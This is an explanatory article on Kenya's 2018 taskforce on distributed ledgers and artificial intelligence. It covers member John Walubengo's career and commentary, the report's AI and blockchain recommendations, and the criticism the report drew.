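# John Walubengo and Kenya's 2018 Taskforce on Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence

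## What was the taskforce, and who was John Walubengo when he joined it?

Kenya's ministry of information and communications technology (ICT) set up the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce in February 2018 to write a national roadmap for blockchain and artificial intelligence. The taskforce consisted of technologists, business people and academics. Its chair was Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic and former permanent secretary (top civil servant) of the ministry. The report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, reached the ICT minister on 25 July 2019, almost fourteen months late. John Walubengo, one of the members, taught computing at the Multimedia University of Kenya and wrote a weekly newspaper column on technology. He later became a deputy data commissioner.

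### Distributed ledgers, AI and the Big Four

A distributed ledger is a record kept in matching copies by several parties, who must agree before anyone adds an entry. A blockchain, the best-known kind, groups entries into blocks and links each block mathematically to the one before it, so that tampering with an old entry breaks the chain. The appeal for a government is that no single office controls the record. In *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, a column in the Nation four weeks after the launch, Walubengo named finance, lands, customs, insurance, the stock market and elections as Kenyan systems that put all trust in one party. A distributed ledger makes it hard to alter an entry later, but it doesn't ensure that the entry was accurate in the first place.

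"Artificial intelligence" had a loose meaning in Kenyan policy at the time. In the same column, Walubengo defined it as any system that acts like humans, and his examples included chess computers, self-driving cars and the phone map that finds the nearest petrol station. He dwelt on pattern-finding, in which a machine compares a chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones and spots a disease that a radiologist missed. He did not mention programs that write text or hold a conversation. The Kenyan National Treasury's *Sector Plan for BPO 2018 2022* (2020) lists AI with blockchain, machine learning and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) as technologies for the state to adopt. Machine learning is a branch of AI, so the list cannot have been meant as a careful classification. The taskforce was also aimed at adoption, according to *Old Cracks New Tech*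 (2021), an Oxford study that found AI already in use in African farming, healthcare and financial services.

President Uhuru Kenyatta's Big Four Agenda for his second term covered manufacturing, affordable housing, food security and universal healthcare. He expected technology to help deliver it. CIO Africa's *Kenya to commission a taskforce on Blockchain and IoT* reported from a speech at Strathmore University in Nairobi that farmers, for instance, would get better weather and crop information and a way to track counterfeit inputs.

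### How the ministry formed it

In that speech, on 27 February 2018, Kenyatta told the ICT ministry to set up a taskforce on blockchain and the internet of things. The next day Joe Mucheru, the Cabinet Secretary (Kenya's title for a minister) for ICT, announced the team. The speed surprised the trade press, but the plan predated the speech. Mucheru had affirmed it in January, when the ministry already had applications to take part, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce*. On 17 January a press report of the coming taskforce was circulating on the mailing list of KICTANet, the Kenya ICT Action Network, a technology policy forum. Hussein (2018), a Nairobi consultant, called it "a step in the right direction". The report's web address mentions artificial intelligence, so AI was probably part of the plan before Kenyatta spoke, although his instruction left it out.

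The notice that gave the taskforce its legal basis appeared in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, on 9 March 2018. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* gives the notice as No. 2095 and dates the taskforce from 28 February, the day Mucheru issued the notice, according to Baraka FM. Baraka FM quotes the notice as covering not only the distributed ledgers ("blockchain and hashgraph") and artificial intelligence in the taskforce's name, but also 5G wireless and the internet of things. Hashgraph is a rival to blockchain that doesn't use a single chain of blocks. The members were to examine how these technologies could help the government deliver the Big Four.

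Mucheru wanted a fifteen-year roadmap aimed mainly at creating jobs. The first recommendations were due within three months and were to cover the next five years, with further milestones in 2027 and 2032. Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence*, a forum copy of a news report from 28 February, lists the areas as financial inclusion, cybersecurity, land titling, elections, a single digital identity and public services in general. Biashara Leo's *Bitange Ndemo To Lead Blockchain Taskforce* adds two smaller tasks, moving start-up incubators beyond Nairobi and looking into an innovation fund.

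Accounts of the timetable differ. In Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce*, Mucheru divides the fifteen years into "four year blocks", but the Abacus text has five-year periods, which fit the milestones and divide evenly into fifteen. It is also unclear how much Mucheru expected by the end of May. Baraka FM mentions a progress report after three months, while Citizen Digital describes something closer to a finished product: a review of blockchain's pros and cons, a plan for using it in government, and an implementation strategy with performance indicators and delivery dates. That is a lot for a panel to produce in three months if the members were part-time, as their jobs suggest.

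Mucheru had to be cautious about virtual currencies because the Central Bank of Kenya and the Capital Markets Authority, which regulates the securities trade, had both warned the public against them. He told reporters that Kenya did not need to be the first mover but should "definitely not" be the last.

### The members

CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* profiled most of the team and listed each person's field.

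| Member | Post in early 2018 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Bitange Ndemo (chair) | University of Nairobi, business school | none given |
| Juliana Rotich | Africa Technology Ventures, venture partner; co-founder of the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi | Technology and industry |
| Stephen Chege | Safaricom (telecoms), director of corporate affairs | Legal and regulatory, scale |
| Charity Wayua | IBM Research Africa, research manager | Research, ease of doing business |
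| Elizabeth Ondula | IBM Research Africa, research software engineer | Technology and blockchain research |
| John Walubengo | Multimedia University, dean of computing and IT | Technology, education and industry |
| Fred Michuki | Mobile Financial Solutions, managing director | Global finance, scale |
| Lesley Mbogo | M-KOPA Solar, head of mobile apps | Technology and e-commerce |
| Michael Onyango | AfricaCreativeHub, project lead; former ICT minister of Kisumu County | Technology, devolution, community and policy |
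| John Gitau | none given | none given |
| Mahmoud Mohamed Noor | none given | none given |

Most of the members' known employers were businesses. Safaricom had a direct stake in the outcome because it runs M-Pesa, the mobile money service, and a national plan for digital payments would affect it. CIO Africa noted that Chege's job there included looking after the company's interests with regulators.

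The taskforce had eleven members, including Ndemo, its chair. Press reports differ on the number mostly because some didn't count him. The Abacus text describes a "10-member taskforce" headed by Ndemo and names ten other people, while most outlets included him and wrote eleven. Citizen Digital also wrote eleven but named twelve, because its list includes a "Steven Rotich" who is on neither CIO Africa's list nor the ministry's. That name looks like an accidental merging of Stephen Chege and Juliana Rotich.

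Korir (2019), writing for the ministry on the day of the handover, named thirteen members besides the chair. Ten match the press lists, if "Lesley Chege" is Lesley Mbogo. The other three, Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi, are not on those lists, and Korir does not explain when they joined or in what capacity. Mucheru may have added them after the launch, or they may have been support staff whom the ministry chose to credit.

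### From three months to seventeen

The taskforce began by asking the public for proposals, which were due by 13 April 2018, according to BitKE's *Kenya Blockchain Taskforce Memoranda / Presentations close on 13th April 2018*. It held hearings from 17 to 19 April, first at Teleposta Towers, the building of Kenya's Ministry of ICT, and then at the Nairobi offices of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The ministry's published schedule lists dozens of names, mostly individuals, along with presenters from Oracle and Huawei and a few people who appeared by video link.

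No report had appeared by the end of May. In October, shortly before a government technology conference, Techweez's *Connected Kenya 2018 summit to precede blockchain taskforces technology report* (2018) described the findings as concluded. The clearest evidence that the report was finished came a month later, when Onyango told an audience at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology that it ran to 192 pages and concentrated on the Big Four (Kondo, 2018, *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*). Onyango added that the taskforce had received about 150 presentations and that about 90 people had come to see it. The taskforce had now asked for an appointment with Mucheru to hand over the report.

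Eight months passed before that handover. People on KICTANet's mailing list grew impatient, and in April 2019 they were writing under the heading *Blockchain Taskforce Report* "Reminder No. 1". One reply mentioned a meeting that week between the ministry and the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA), and guessed that the ministry had given an update there. Mucheru received the report at Teleposta Towers on 25 July, seventeen months after he announced the taskforce, whose work was meant to take three months.

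Neither side gave a reason for the delay. Korir does not mention it, and Walubengo, in the Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, said only that the report had been expected towards the end of 2018 and that late was better than never. Onyango's comment suggests that by November the members had stopped writing and were waiting for the minister. But a full diary seems a weak explanation for eight months, and the text may have changed in the meantime. Korir gives no page count to compare with Onyango's 192, and Walubengo calls the document only "fairly bulky", so neither account shows whether Mucheru received the same text that Onyango had described.

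### Walubengo's career

Walubengo came to the taskforce with a background in teaching and network security. CIO Africa's profile lists a first degree in mathematics and computing from Kenyatta University, a master's in strategic business IT from the University of Portsmouth, and more than twenty years of IT training and consulting. Walubengo had directed IT courses at Strathmore University before moving to Multimedia University, and in 2018 was studying for a doctorate at the University of Nairobi. Walubengo also held professional certificates in Cisco networking and information systems auditing. The profile lists secure networks as Walubengo's speciality, while a biography published later that year for the re:publica conference in Accra lists ICT governance, security, policy and strategy. Neither lists AI or blockchain as a field of expertise.

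CIO Africa and Baraka FM call Walubengo dean of the university's computing faculty, while the *Nation* columns list Walubengo only as a lecturer there. Walubengo could have held both posts, since deans also teach. But re:publica lists the role of founding dean under past experience, so the deanship may have ended during 2018.

According to re:publica, Walubengo was also appointed to the government's data protection taskforce in the same period. That taskforce was set up to develop a national policy and rules on privacy. It also overran, and a notice in the Kenya Gazette (2019) of 1 March extended its term. Walubengo was therefore advising the ministry on how to spread technologies that use large amounts of data and on how to protect people's data at about the same time.

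The second subject became Walubengo's career. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, and in November 2020 Immaculate Kassait became the first head of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Walubengo later joined the office as a Deputy Data Commissioner. The exact date is not established, but the earliest firm one is 1 July 2025, when ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2025) records the "Deputy Data Commissioner in charge of Compliance" at a registration drive for farm businesses in Naivasha. Two weeks later Walubengo stood in for Kassait at a Nairobi summit and spoke on regulating data, AI and digital platforms. In the talk, Walubengo announced a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed.

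An undated speaker page from the Africa Bitcoin Conference lists a different portfolio of research, policy and quality assurance. The office's own bulletin is the better source for July 2025. The conference page may reflect a reshuffle before or after that date. ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026) does not resolve the discrepancy, because its March 2026 entry lists only "Deputy Data Commissioner".

When Kassait's single six-year term ran out, Walubengo applied to be Data Commissioner. A "Nyonges John Walubengo", evidently the same person, was one of 13 people shortlisted from 152 applicants, according to Capital FM's *MCK boss among 13 shortlisted for Data Commissioner role* (2026). The job went to Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, who was also on the shortlist. Parliament had approved her appointment by 2 December 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026).

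### Walubengo's share in the report

Walubengo is named in every list of members from the launch to the handover, but it is harder to document who drafted what. The magazine CIO Africa placed him under the heading "Technology, Education and Industry", which suggests what he might have contributed but does not prove what he wrote. Some of the visible activity was outreach. In a message of 5 March 2018, preserved by KICTANet (2018), he told the mailing list about an open blockchain day at the University of Nairobi, and the first *Nation* column included the invitation to send ideas to the taskforce.

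In his 2019 column, written after the handover, Walubengo set out the report's recommendations and urged Kenyans to read it, but didn't mention that he had sat on the taskforce. The Africa Bitcoin Conference page describes him as "Part of Kenyan Taskforce that delivered the KE Blockchain Report". None of these accounts attributes a particular chapter or recommendation to him.

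## What did the report recommend on adopting and regulating AI?

The report the ministry published has 123 pages, 69 fewer than the one Onyango described in November 2018, though a tighter layout could explain some of the difference. Two accounts describe its contents in the most detail. *Old Cracks New Tech*, by the Nairobi-based researcher Nanjala Nyabola, cites it by page. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* quotes it at length and puts the number of recommendations at 12.

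The taskforce justified both technologies mainly as remedies for corruption. According to Ogundeji's *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (2019), it reasoned that automated transactions need fewer intermediaries, which leaves officials less room for arbitrary decisions, and that a permanent trail lets auditors and police check what happened. Mucheru said there was reason to believe this would defeat corruption, as Rizack reported in *Mucheru* (2019). The foreign evidence was weaker than his claim. Business Daily reported that the taskforce cited Spain, Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as great successes against graft, but Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war* describes the last three as only "looking to reform" their land registries, which doesn't show that the new registries would reduce corruption.

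### What AI was supposed to do

The taskforce claimed three benefits for AI: data analytics, more efficient decisions and prediction. These overlap, since analytics finds patterns in large sets of records, prediction applies those patterns to future events, and an official with both can decide without reading every file. In Nyabola's summary, the underlying premise was that a government with enough information makes better decisions. All three benefits therefore depend on somebody collecting the information first.

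The proposed uses followed the Big Four. The AI uses in the table come from Nyabola, who cites page 41 of the report for all of them. The blockchain uses come from Business Daily and a list of recommendations that BitcoinKE published.

| Priority | AI | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Shorter triage times; specialist doctors closer to patients | Tracing medicines; protecting medical records |
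| Food security | Predicting droughts and pest attacks from weather data | Tracing food to its origin; subsidy tokens |
| Manufacturing | Anticipating machine failure; reducing waste | Tracing goods to expose counterfeits |
| Housing | Search tools for landlords, renters and buyers; property valuation | Matching buyers to sellers |

In the manufacturing proposal, sensors record a machine's heat and vibration, and a program compares the readings with those from before earlier breakdowns so the factory can replace a part before it fails. This requires a long record of breakdowns. Drought prediction similarly needs a long record of weather, and property valuation needs a reliable record of sales.

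The taskforce cited two start-ups as evidence that Kenyans could build such systems (page 39). Twiga Foods moves farm produce to small retailers through a cashless mobile platform. The taskforce said the company combined AI and blockchain to track goods and build up verifiable credit information, so that it could lend to traders who would not otherwise qualify. M-Shule teaches by text message, using software that continually assesses a pupil's ability and adjusts the next lesson to match. Ndemo raised a similar idea at the handover, saying that AI could support "personalised virtual lessons", according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019).

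Nyabola thinks the local examples helped the taskforce's case by making Kenya look nearly ready for AI and in need only of helpful policy. But the examples are modest. She found that Twiga's use of AI was at an early stage, with little public information about it, and M-Shule had run a pilot in 15 schools in 2018. Both are private companies, so they are weak evidence that a ministry could run an AI system. M-Shule's expansion also slowed while the state reviewed the school curriculum, which Nyabola takes to show that good software still depends on competent policy in the field it serves.

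### The risks it named

The taskforce did not present AI as harmless. Nyabola lists four dangers from the report:

- mass unemployment, particularly in the civil service, as tasks become automated;
- violations of privacy as the state becomes better able to watch citizens and gather data on them;
- unethical systems, including those with built-in bias or bad training data;
- weaponisation, both in cyberattacks and in physical form, such as drones.

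The first is awkward for a roadmap that Mucheru wanted mainly to create jobs. The report did include ideas for reducing unemployment, such as a digital coin, but these might not help a clerk whose work had been automated.

Akello (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya*, a policy brief for the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, gives much the same list of risks, citing page 42 of the report for weaponisation, human redundancy and risks to privacy. Akello adds that the taskforce blamed these risks on the lack of regulation.

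The report's most specific warning was about AI trained on foreign data (page 43). Local training data was scarce, so many existing systems had been trained on data from countries unlike Kenya and could give poor or dangerous results in Kenya. For example, a credit-scoring program trained on data from borrowers with monthly salaries and bank cards may treat a market trader's small, irregular mobile payments as a sign of trouble, although they are normal in that work. The program can therefore refuse a reliable customer even when it works as its makers intended.

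The taskforce recommended more local research (page 46). That is sensible, but such research needs Kenyan data, and a state that gathers more data to make systems fairer also becomes better able to watch people. The taskforce named both unfairness and surveillance as dangers, but it doesn't explain in either Nyabola's or Akello's account how to reduce one without increasing the other.

### The rules it proposed

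ITWeb Africa describes a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules) as the taskforce's "primary step for innovation". Nyabola understands the proposal (page 79) as suspending laws that might prohibit some AI activities. Business Daily describes a narrower sandbox, for financial technology, which would cover a lending app but not a program that reads X-rays. Kenya did not get a general AI sandbox quickly, since a later round table in Nairobi still recommended one, according to The Standard's *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox*.

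The taskforce also wanted the government to bring the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 into full operation, with a national coordination committee and regular enforcement. This would help against hackers, and so reduce part of the weaponisation risk. It would do little for someone denied a loan by a biased program, because the lender may not have committed any computer crime.

Huduma Namba, the national digital identity number, had a larger role. The taskforce wanted it to be a "single source of truth", so that every government office would check a person against the same record instead of keeping its own. The scheme called for biometric data, such as fingerprints, from every resident over six. Nyabola reports that the taskforce treated both the number and the cybercrime law as ways to speed up the use of AI and distributed ledgers (page 102). The identity database was the only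 recommendation she found that the government had begun to carry out by 2021. One taskforce member wanted to go further and put all Huduma Namba data on a government blockchain, according to CoinGeek, an industry news site. A record that nobody can alter is poorly suited to personal details, because they are sometimes wrong and people sometimes have good reason to remove them.

The last proposal was a national "brains trust", a group of experts who would follow AI developments abroad and help the ministry prepare for their effects (page 98). ITWeb Africa describes a broader role for the group, managing all emerging technologies. Neither account includes testing AI systems before release among the group's tasks. The government assigned that task only in 2026, to a planned Kenya AI Safety Institute, according to The Star (2026).

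### Permissive or protective?

Readers interpreted these proposals differently. Nyabola writes that the taskforce wanted "a permissive regulatory environment" to encourage innovation and keep Kenya ahead of its neighbours. South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* suggests almost the opposite in its headline, and reports that effective regulation would balance the protection of citizens with private innovation. CNBC Africa's *Bitange Ndemo on why Africa should move quickly in adopting blockchain technologies* (2021) also mentions a call to regulate the two technologies, but its wording is so close to South Africa Today's that it may not be independent evidence.

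Akello's brief is better evidence that the report recommended protections, because it cites a page. On page 44, Akello found recommendations for policies that promote AI and protect human rights, for an ecosystem that supports AI development, and for an analysis of AI's risks with measures to reduce them. Nyabola's summary of the report's main points omits the human rights policies.

The two readings are compatible if they describe different parts of the report. The taskforce said it aimed to protect people, and it was fairly firm about finance. According to Business Daily, it wanted strong consumer protection, a law compelling financial institutions to report fraud, and a Central Bank that used blockchain and AI to check their reports. The specific AI measures in these accounts would mostly make adoption easier. None of the accounts describes a duty to test a system for bias, explain an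 automated decision or give citizens a way to appeal against one. Nyabola's word "permissive" therefore fits the AI proposals better than the headline about regulation does, although it understates the protection the taskforce said it wanted.

### The blockchain proposals

The report gave more space to blockchain than to AI, and its proposals for blockchain were more definite. The taskforce wanted the government to computerise all existing land records, then amend the Land Registration Act and the Community Land Act to allow electronic titles. Ndemo argued that a blockchain registry would help people prove ownership, and so get credit, while reducing corruption in the existing system.

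The report recommended that the electoral commission introduce blockchain gradually, using it first to tally votes for members of county assemblies and moving on to the presidential count only after the public had gained confidence in it. According to the Nation, Ndemo explained that parties would receive results as they came in, so they would know the winner before the announcement and have less to dispute.

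The taskforce also recommended a digital fiat currency, which is digital money issued by the central bank. A member told Techweez that it would help track the flow of money and people's identities. Such tracking would be useful against graft, but it is also a form of financial surveillance. Ndemo later said the taskforce was "not very enthusiastic at the moment" about the idea and wanted people to understand tokens first, according to CoinGeek.

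### How a subsidy token would work

The taskforce suggested distributing farm subsidies, including those for fertiliser, through a blockchain "Agri-token" tied to each citizen's identity. It separately recommended using AI and analytics to detect fraud in the food sector. Business Daily explains the token's purpose but not how it would work.

Suppose the state owes a farmer two bags of cheap fertiliser. The agriculture ministry checks her Huduma Namba and issues two tokens to her account. The ministry, the county government, a bank and a farmers' cooperative each hold a copy of the ledger, which now shows her two tokens. She gives one to a dealer in exchange for a bag, and every copy records the transfer. When the dealer claims payment from the state, the parties mark the token as used. If the dealer tries to claim again, the claim fails because the copies show that the token has been used.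 An official would need the other parties' agreement to delete the farmer's entry and give her tokens to a cousin.

The ledger cannot show whether the farmer exists. If a corrupt official registers a hundred invented farmers at the start, all four copies will list them. The ledger also cannot show whether the bag contained fertiliser, or whether the farmer sold her token to the dealer for cash and went home without any.

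An AI program might help with these cases by comparing the tokens a dealer redeems with the stock a wholesaler delivered, and flagging a dealer who received 100 bags but claimed for 400. It could also flag fifty farmers who share one telephone number. A flag is only a reason to look more closely, so an inspector would still have to visit. The taskforce's warning about foreign data applies here, because a program trained elsewhere might treat a shared telephone as evidence of fraud when a cooperative has registered its members together. If the state stopped payments automatically whenever the program flagged a case, honest farmers could miss the planting season.

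The token may not need a blockchain, since an ordinary government database can also reject a second claim. The blockchain adds something only if the other parties are independent of the ministry and can refuse a false change. If the ministry controls all four copies, the farmer still has to trust the ministry.

### The critics

Nyabola mainly criticizes the AI proposals for being vague. She found the taskforce far more interested in distributed ledgers, and more specific about them. The page references support her, since everything that she and Akello cite on AI's uses and risks in Kenya falls between pages 39 and 46. She also thinks the risks are hard to assess because the government didn't make clear what it meant by AI. A program that predicts machine failure may use similar methods to one that decides who gets a public service, but a mistake by the second can deny a citizen her rights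 rather than cost a factory some money.

Nyabola fears that the loose plan for carrying out the proposals would produce another large state project with unclear deadlines and no measure of success, and she cites the planned technology city at Konza as a precedent. *It's time to more closely examine Kenya's plans for a digital future*, a 2019 column in Business Daily, raised similar doubts and called the intended outcomes "rather ambitious". They included the elimination of corruption and a better national anti-corruption rating by 2022. The taskforce's preference for trials partly answers these doubts. Sandboxes and a vote count that begins with county assemblies would let the government find out at little expense whether an idea works, though it would have to be willing to abandon those that don't.

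Nyabola's criticism on privacy is more serious. The taskforce listed surveillance as a danger, but she says it did not let major concerns about privacy and autonomy affect its plans for using AI. It wanted the government to be the main collector of data and named profitability as a desirable result. Kenya did not yet have a Data Protection Act when the taskforce finished, but that does not explain why its proposals lacked safeguards. Perhaps the members left the subject to the separate data protection taskforce, on which Walubengo also sat.

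According to Business Daily, the report's proposals included technology for managing patients' consent to the use of their medical records, and rewards for patients who offer their data for research. The rewards would partly answer another of Nyabola's objections, that Kenyans had given data for free to medical AI projects whose university founders later set up companies to profit from them. But she also doubts that people can give informed consent when nobody has explained the technology to them, and rewards do not solve that. Other proposals would have added to the problem. One, listed by South Africa Today, was a "health token" to reward citizens for a healthy lifestyle, which the state could hardly award without collecting evidence of how people live.

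People in the blockchain business focused on initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which an organisation raises money by selling new digital tokens to the public. The taskforce wanted a legal framework that would let citizens and small firms raise funds this way. It also wanted Kenya to try an "infrastructure coin", arguing that the government could reduce its foreign debt by selling tokens locally. That would replace foreign debt with domestic debt if buyers expected their money back, and otherwise buyers would carry the risk that the project earned nothing. The Capital Markets Authority had already warned the public about virtual currencies.

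Neither of the two industry figures Ogundeji interviewed attacked the idea itself. Suyash Sumaroo, whose Mauritian firm Horizon Africa was developing systems for regulated token sales, thought a framework would benefit Kenya but wanted the government to go further. He proposed precise technical requirements enforced by smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Such a program could, for example, hold investors' money until a builder reached a certain stage. Sumaroo's firm stood to gain from rules of this kind.

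Peter Dole of Land LayBy Group, a Kenyan-owned company that ran a blockchain land listing, objected to "an element of centralisation" and wanted decentralisation from the start. His objection seems partly justified, because the taskforce proposed a single identity database, a central bank currency and a National Payment Gateway to carry all digital payments. Each would rely on one central institution, while Walubengo had argued for blockchain on the grounds that records should not depend on one institution. The taskforce could reply that a state needs some central services and that the gateway would lower costs by connecting banks with mobile money, but the published accounts include no such reply.

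Dole also asked for disclosure of any interests in what the taskforce recommended. Mucheru said, with evident approval, that the recommendations "have come from the industry". The companies the report discussed included Safaricom, whose director of corporate affairs sat on the taskforce.

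## What did Walubengo say in public about the taskforce's work?

Walubengo commented on the taskforce for more than six years, first as a columnist for the *Nation* and later for KICTANet. He repeatedly said that a public record is unsafe while a single party controls it, but he became less hopeful that the government would address the problem.

### The case for blockchain in March 2018

One of Walubengo's first comments was about skills. On 5 March 2018, a member of KICTANet's mailing list asked whether universities taught the new technologies. Walubengo (2018), in *Bitange to head Taskforce on Blockchain*, replied that Kenyan computing degrees had included AI and machine learning for ten years but did not cover blockchain or the internet of things. He expected students to apply the programming they already knew to these once they got used to a new way of thinking.

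Walubengo set out his main argument in the Nation later that month. He wrote about single points of "trust" failure, meaning parties that everyone has to trust and that can therefore abuse that trust. He counted public registries, Uber, Facebook and Google among them, and thought blockchain-based rivals could disrupt them. He wanted the taskforce to work out what policies, institutions and technical arrangements Kenya needed, and to identify the risks.

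On AI, Walubengo argued that a program that reads chest X-rays could bring good radiology to rural areas, which have few radiologists. But its decisions are only as good as its data, he said, and faulty data could have "potentially fatal outcomes". Because the data must be reliable, he concluded, "one would naturally want to store" it on a blockchain.

### Would a blockchain make AI data reliable?

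The last step doesn't follow, because a blockchain protects data only against later alteration.

Suppose several hospitals pool 10,000 chest X-rays to train a program, and radiologists label each image "tuberculosis" or "healthy". One tired radiologist marks 200 tuberculosis cases as healthy. The hospitals' computers check that each entry comes from an authorised doctor and has the right format, but they do not check the diagnosis before adding the entry to their copies of the blockchain. The blockchain therefore preserves the wrong labels even though it is working as intended. The program learns from those 200 images to treat certain shadows as harmless, and it later classifies a sick patient as healthy.

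The hospitals could correct the label by adding a new entry that replaces the old one. But a second radiologist would first have to read the images and find the mistake, and Walubengo's example starts from a shortage of radiologists. The hospitals could require two radiologists to sign every label. The second reading would improve the data, but an ordinary database could enforce the same rule.

A dataset can also be misleading even when all its labels are correct. If all the X-rays come from modern machines in Nairobi, the program may do badly on blurrier images from an old machine in a rural clinic, where Walubengo wanted to use it. The report's warning about foreign training data is about the same problem.

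A blockchain would still have some value because nobody could quietly change the labels later to sabotage the program or hide a hospital's errors, and investigators looking into a death could establish which data the program had learned from. Copying every image into every ledger would take a lot of storage, so the hospitals would probably record only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the image. They couldn't recover the original image from its fingerprint.

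KICTANet members raised similar doubts. On 1 March, in the same thread as Walubengo's comment about degrees, Mwendwa Kivuva warned that a land registry on a blockchain "may initially start with lies", because powerful people could compromise the officials who enter the data. Kivuva had himself worked on a blockchain system for university certificates. Another reply on the list called blockchain slow and "not a panacea", and advised members to consider how much data each transaction would have to store. Walubengo acknowledged in his column that there would be risks, but did not mention false entries as a limit on what a blockchain could do.

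### Elections and a talk for the taskforce

On 17 July 2018, while the taskforce was working, Walubengo applied his argument to elections in the KICTANet thread *Kenya IGF Online Discussions. Day 3. Developments in Fintech and E-commerce* (2018). He wrote that the "core advantage" of a distributed ledger in Kenya was shared control, which did not require a cryptocurrency. Two officials at the electoral commission had the final say on results. He proposed that the commission, the judiciary, political parties, civil society and professional bodies should each run part of the system, under an amended law, and jointly determine the record of votes. Nobody would then need to demand that the commission open its servers, as the opposition had after the 2017 election.

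One member asked how the system would keep votes anonymous while preventing impersonation. Fernando, another member, objected that Kenya first had to fix its registration of people "from birth to death". The report's gradual plan for blockchain vote counts was more cautious than Walubengo's proposal.

In the same post Walubengo suggested that Nairobi residents could earn "Green-Tokens" for reducing pollution and lose them for adding to it. The report's "health token" is a similar idea, but this is weak evidence of his influence because people in the blockchain business often proposed tokens as rewards.

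On 22 October 2018 Walubengo gave a half-hour talk, *Blockchain – Challenges and prospects for Kenya*, at a Kabarak University computing conference. The programme listed the taskforce as his affiliation and described the talk as "A perspective from the AI and Blockchain Taskforce in Kenya".

### Welcoming the report

In January, Hussein (2019) asked in *Relation between blockchain and real world* what was holding up a report that, according to rumour, "was ready a long time ago". Walubengo was milder when he welcomed the report in the Nation the week after the July handover.

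In 2018 he had described AI as systems that act like humans, but in this column he described it as training machines with data so that they can find patterns and use them to predict events or take action. The newer definition better fits the report's proposals on drought and machine failure. Most of the column, though, was about blockchain and corruption.

He was now more specific about who abuses central control. He wrote that the ICT director of a ministry or agency controls its public records, and that junior technicians can commit fraud without the director's knowledge. His examples were the registries for land, medicine distribution and insurance claims. On a blockchain, separate computers "running under different jurisdictions" would apply agreed rules to each transaction, so a corrupt official would have to subvert several organisations instead of one.

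This is a good argument about insiders who tamper with a database, because they already have the passwords. It applies less well to officials whose job is to create the records, such as a land officer who registers a stolen plot with convincing papers.

Walubengo also defended the proposed central bank token. He expected "die-hard" bitcoin believers to see a contradiction, since bitcoin has no central control and the token would have a central issuer. He answered that speculation made bitcoin highly volatile, and that Kenya had to choose what suited its stage of development. He described a system in which the Central Bank would keep its records on a blockchain and exchange tokens with retail banks. He didn't mind whether people called the tokens cryptocurrencies.

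The bitcoin supporters have a point that he did not answer. In 2018 he had listed finance among the systems that put too much trust in one party. If the retail banks held their own copies of the ledger, the Central Bank could not secretly change a past transfer, which fits his argument about records. But the bank could still issue as many tokens as it liked, which bitcoin's rules are meant to prevent. His position is therefore consistent only if he wanted to decentralise the records and not control of money. He urged the bank to explore the benefits as well as the risks. In 2023 the bank concluded that the "allure" of central bank digital currencies was fading (CoinDesk, 2023).

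### Fifty per cent

About a year after the handover, Walubengo "reluctantly" gave the country's blockchain and AI initiatives a score of 50 per cent in the Nation's *Is Kenya's blockchain and AI dream dead?*

AI had done better, with banks, shops, insurers, and transport and telecoms firms using it to recommend products, set discounts and spot fraud. Walubengo distinguished predictive analytics, which estimates the probability of an event, from prescriptive analytics, which recommends what to do about it. For example, a bank might use the first to predict that a customer is about to leave and the second to recommend offering her a lower fee. He wrote that prescriptive analytics could "guarantee" a future event, which is too strong, since the customer may leave anyway. He had not yet seen a similar level of AI use in government, although its work includes health, education, security and agriculture.

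Blockchain had made less progress, particularly in tokenised assets, which are real things, such as land, shares or educational certificates, that have a digital counterpart on a blockchain. Walubengo blamed a shortage of skills and a lack of will to fight corruption. He complained that many enthusiasts preferred trading cryptocurrencies to building local systems. He suspected that the officials who would have to approve the new systems were benefiting from the existing ones, which were easy to compromise. He had been more optimistic about skills in March 2018, when he expected computing students to adapt.

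That suspicion poses a problem for the taskforce's case for using blockchain against corruption. The corrupt ICT directors whom a blockchain is meant to stop are also the most likely to reject it. If each ministry can decide for itself, the honest ones may adopt the technology first, where it will do the least good. Walubengo did not suggest a way to make the others adopt it.

The score is hard to defend. Walubengo gave no criteria for it, and he seems to have balanced good progress in the private sector's use of AI against poor progress in most other areas. But firms had their own reasons to use AI, and he offered no evidence that the report influenced them. He also said that the government, which the taskforce was meant to help, had done little with either technology, so a score for the government's work alone should have been well below 50.

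Walubengo told accountants much the same in October 2020. In *Blockchain & Cryptos*, his slides for their professional institute, he reported very little use of blockchain for public records but a lot of activity in cryptocurrencies (Walubengo, 2020). He warned about money laundering and fake coins, and recommended a regulatory sandbox as the best way to balance innovation with consumer protection. He also suggested replacing cash payments to elderly people with tokens that providers of food or healthcare could redeem.

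### "Everything went quiet"

In January 2023 Walubengo (2023) opened a KICTANet column, *Blockchain Strategy*, by complaining that Kenya had launched its strategy "with much fanfare" and then gone "deadly quiet". He repeated the complaint on 5 August 2024 in *Government Indifference Hampering Kenya's Crypto Landscape*, writing that "everything went quiet" after the report, at least on the government's side.

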